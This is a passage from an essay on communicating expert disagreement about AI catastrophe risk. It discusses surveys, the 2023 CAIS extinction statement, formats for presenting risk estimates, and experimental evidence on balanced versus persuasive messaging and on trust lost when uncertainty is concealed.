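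Respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey split almost evenly over whether the risk of AI catastrophe is at least 10%, so there is no equivalent of the 97% consensus among climate scientists. Even a large majority of experts wouldn't persuade everyone. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment in which stronger agreement among experts increased support for an environmental policy among people who trusted scientists, but reduced it among those who didn't, perhaps because they suspected collusion.

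A 2026 experiment tested a smaller majority, the 65% of scientists who supported expanding nuclear energy. Its 1,634 American participants guessed what share of scientists, of their own party or of the other party held that view, then saw the actual figure and guessed again. People who saw the figure for scientists raised their estimates by about nine percentage points more than people who saw figures for a party, and conservatives revised theirs less than liberals did.

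Messages about a participant's own party lowered estimates by about seven points compared with messages about the other party. The researchers thought this resembled a backfire effect, in which a message pushes people away from what it claims. But a Gallup poll had found that only 39% of Democrats favoured nuclear energy, so a Democrat who guessed 50% and then saw a similar figure should lower her estimate. Every group in the experiment also saw a message, so the experiment can't show whether learning what scientists think made anyone more favourable to nuclear power.

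### What a signature shows

The best-known attempt to show agreement about AI risk is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023. It says reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Hinton, Altman and Amodei all signed it. Because leading researchers and company heads publicly called the risk serious, it became harder to dismiss as a fringe concern.

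The statement doesn't give a probability, a date or a policy. Someone who puts the risk at 50% could sign it, and so could someone who puts it at 0.1%, because a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average. The signatures also don't show what share of experts agree, because people who disagree don't sign. A survey with a low response rate has a similar weakness, but it at least records the answers of people who think the risk is small.

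Public responses to the statement are ambiguous in the same way. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. In a follow-up survey, the most common reason people gave for disagreeing was that other problems were more important (36%), while 23% said that AI wouldn't cause extinction and 22% that it wasn't a threat yet. Some people who rejected the comparison with nuclear war might still support measures to reduce the risk from AI.

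### A number, a range or an explanation

The International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts published in February 2026, gives no single probability of catastrophe and describes in words how experts differ. This avoids false precision, but van der Bles and colleagues cite research showing that people vary considerably in what they take terms such as "likely" to mean. Other formats omit different information, as these examples from the surveys and forecasts show.

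| Format | Example | What readers don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability | 5%, the median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey | That answers ran from 0% to 100% |
| Range | 0.12% to 20%, the final medians in the 2023 collaboration | That the two figures come from opposing groups |
| Description in words | Experts differ widely | Whether they differ by a factor of two or a thousand |
| Conditional estimates | 2% by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, from the 2026 panel | How likely each rate of progress is |

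A communicator could combine these formats by giving each group's figure and the main question that divides them. Readers would then know what evidence to look for, such as signs of how quickly AI is improving. This would not fit in a headline. Researchers would also need to test whether people understand it better than a single number.

### Balanced briefings

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested whether a balanced account is less convincing, as communicators often fear. They studied 2,928 British adults who had not yet had a Covid-19 vaccine. One group read a persuasive message adapted from a health service website, and another read a version that also described side effects, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. Overall, the two groups placed about equal trust in their messages, but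 people who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced version more.

In a second experiment, on nuclear power, people trusted the balanced message more than the persuasive one, but those who read the persuasive message supported nuclear power more strongly. Campaigners seeking support for a pause in AI development may therefore have reason to avoid balanced messages, but this reason does not apply to officials who want people to make up their own minds.

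Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies give people more time with balanced information. The organisers of a deliberative poll ask a random sample of the public for their views, give them a briefing and a chance to question experts who disagree, and then ask the same questions again. For AI risk, the organisers would need speakers who represent more than the two extremes, and should vary the speaking order in case the last speaker has the most influence.

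The organisers could also ask participants what share of surveyed researchers gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and what each side considers its best argument, because a change in participants' own estimates wouldn't show that they had become better judges. If they answered these questions better after the briefing, the briefing would have helped them understand the dispute, even if they still disagreed about the risk.

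### The case against openness

Interested parties can exploit admitted doubt. Gustafson and Rice note that disinformation campaigns have portrayed research on tobacco and climate change as unsettled. In *Expert Disagreement* (2017), the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman observes that the two main positions in the climate debate are "Yes" and "Maybe", rather than "Yes" and "No". Companies that want to avoid regulation don't have to prove AI is safe if "maybe" is enough to delay a decision. Campaigners can use the same doubt to argue that AI development must stop because nobody has ruled out extinction.

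Warning people about misleading claims before they hear them may help. Gustafson and Rice list two climate experiments in which portraying scientists as divided made the scientists seem less certain, but an advance warning could prevent this. The method suits disputes in which someone has exaggerated the disagreement. With AI, a communicator would have to admit that the disagreement is real and explain that it doesn't show the risk is small.

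Officials who hide uncertainty can lose more trust later if their estimate turns out to be wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a Covid-19 vaccine. Some read that it was 60% effective, and others that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. Both groups trusted the official equally at first. They then learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40%, below even the bottom of the range. Trust fell in both groups, but by 0.34 standard deviations more among those who had read the confident announcement.

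This experiment tested the effect of hiding uncertainty about a number, not of hiding disagreement among experts. The confident official also said that the vaccine would allow the government to lift restrictions, while the other official said only that it might. Some of the lost trust may have been a reaction to that promise.

Even so, the argument against concealment is probably stronger for AI than for vaccines, because AI experts already disagree in public. If an official presented 10% as the settled probability of catastrophe, LeCun would probably contradict her quickly. Sandman advises experts who can't credibly claim a consensus to acknowledge uncertainty instead of fighting each other in public. Opposing AI experts could do this in a joint statement, but it would need to include each side's estimate, because an agreed range alone would hide how much they disagree.
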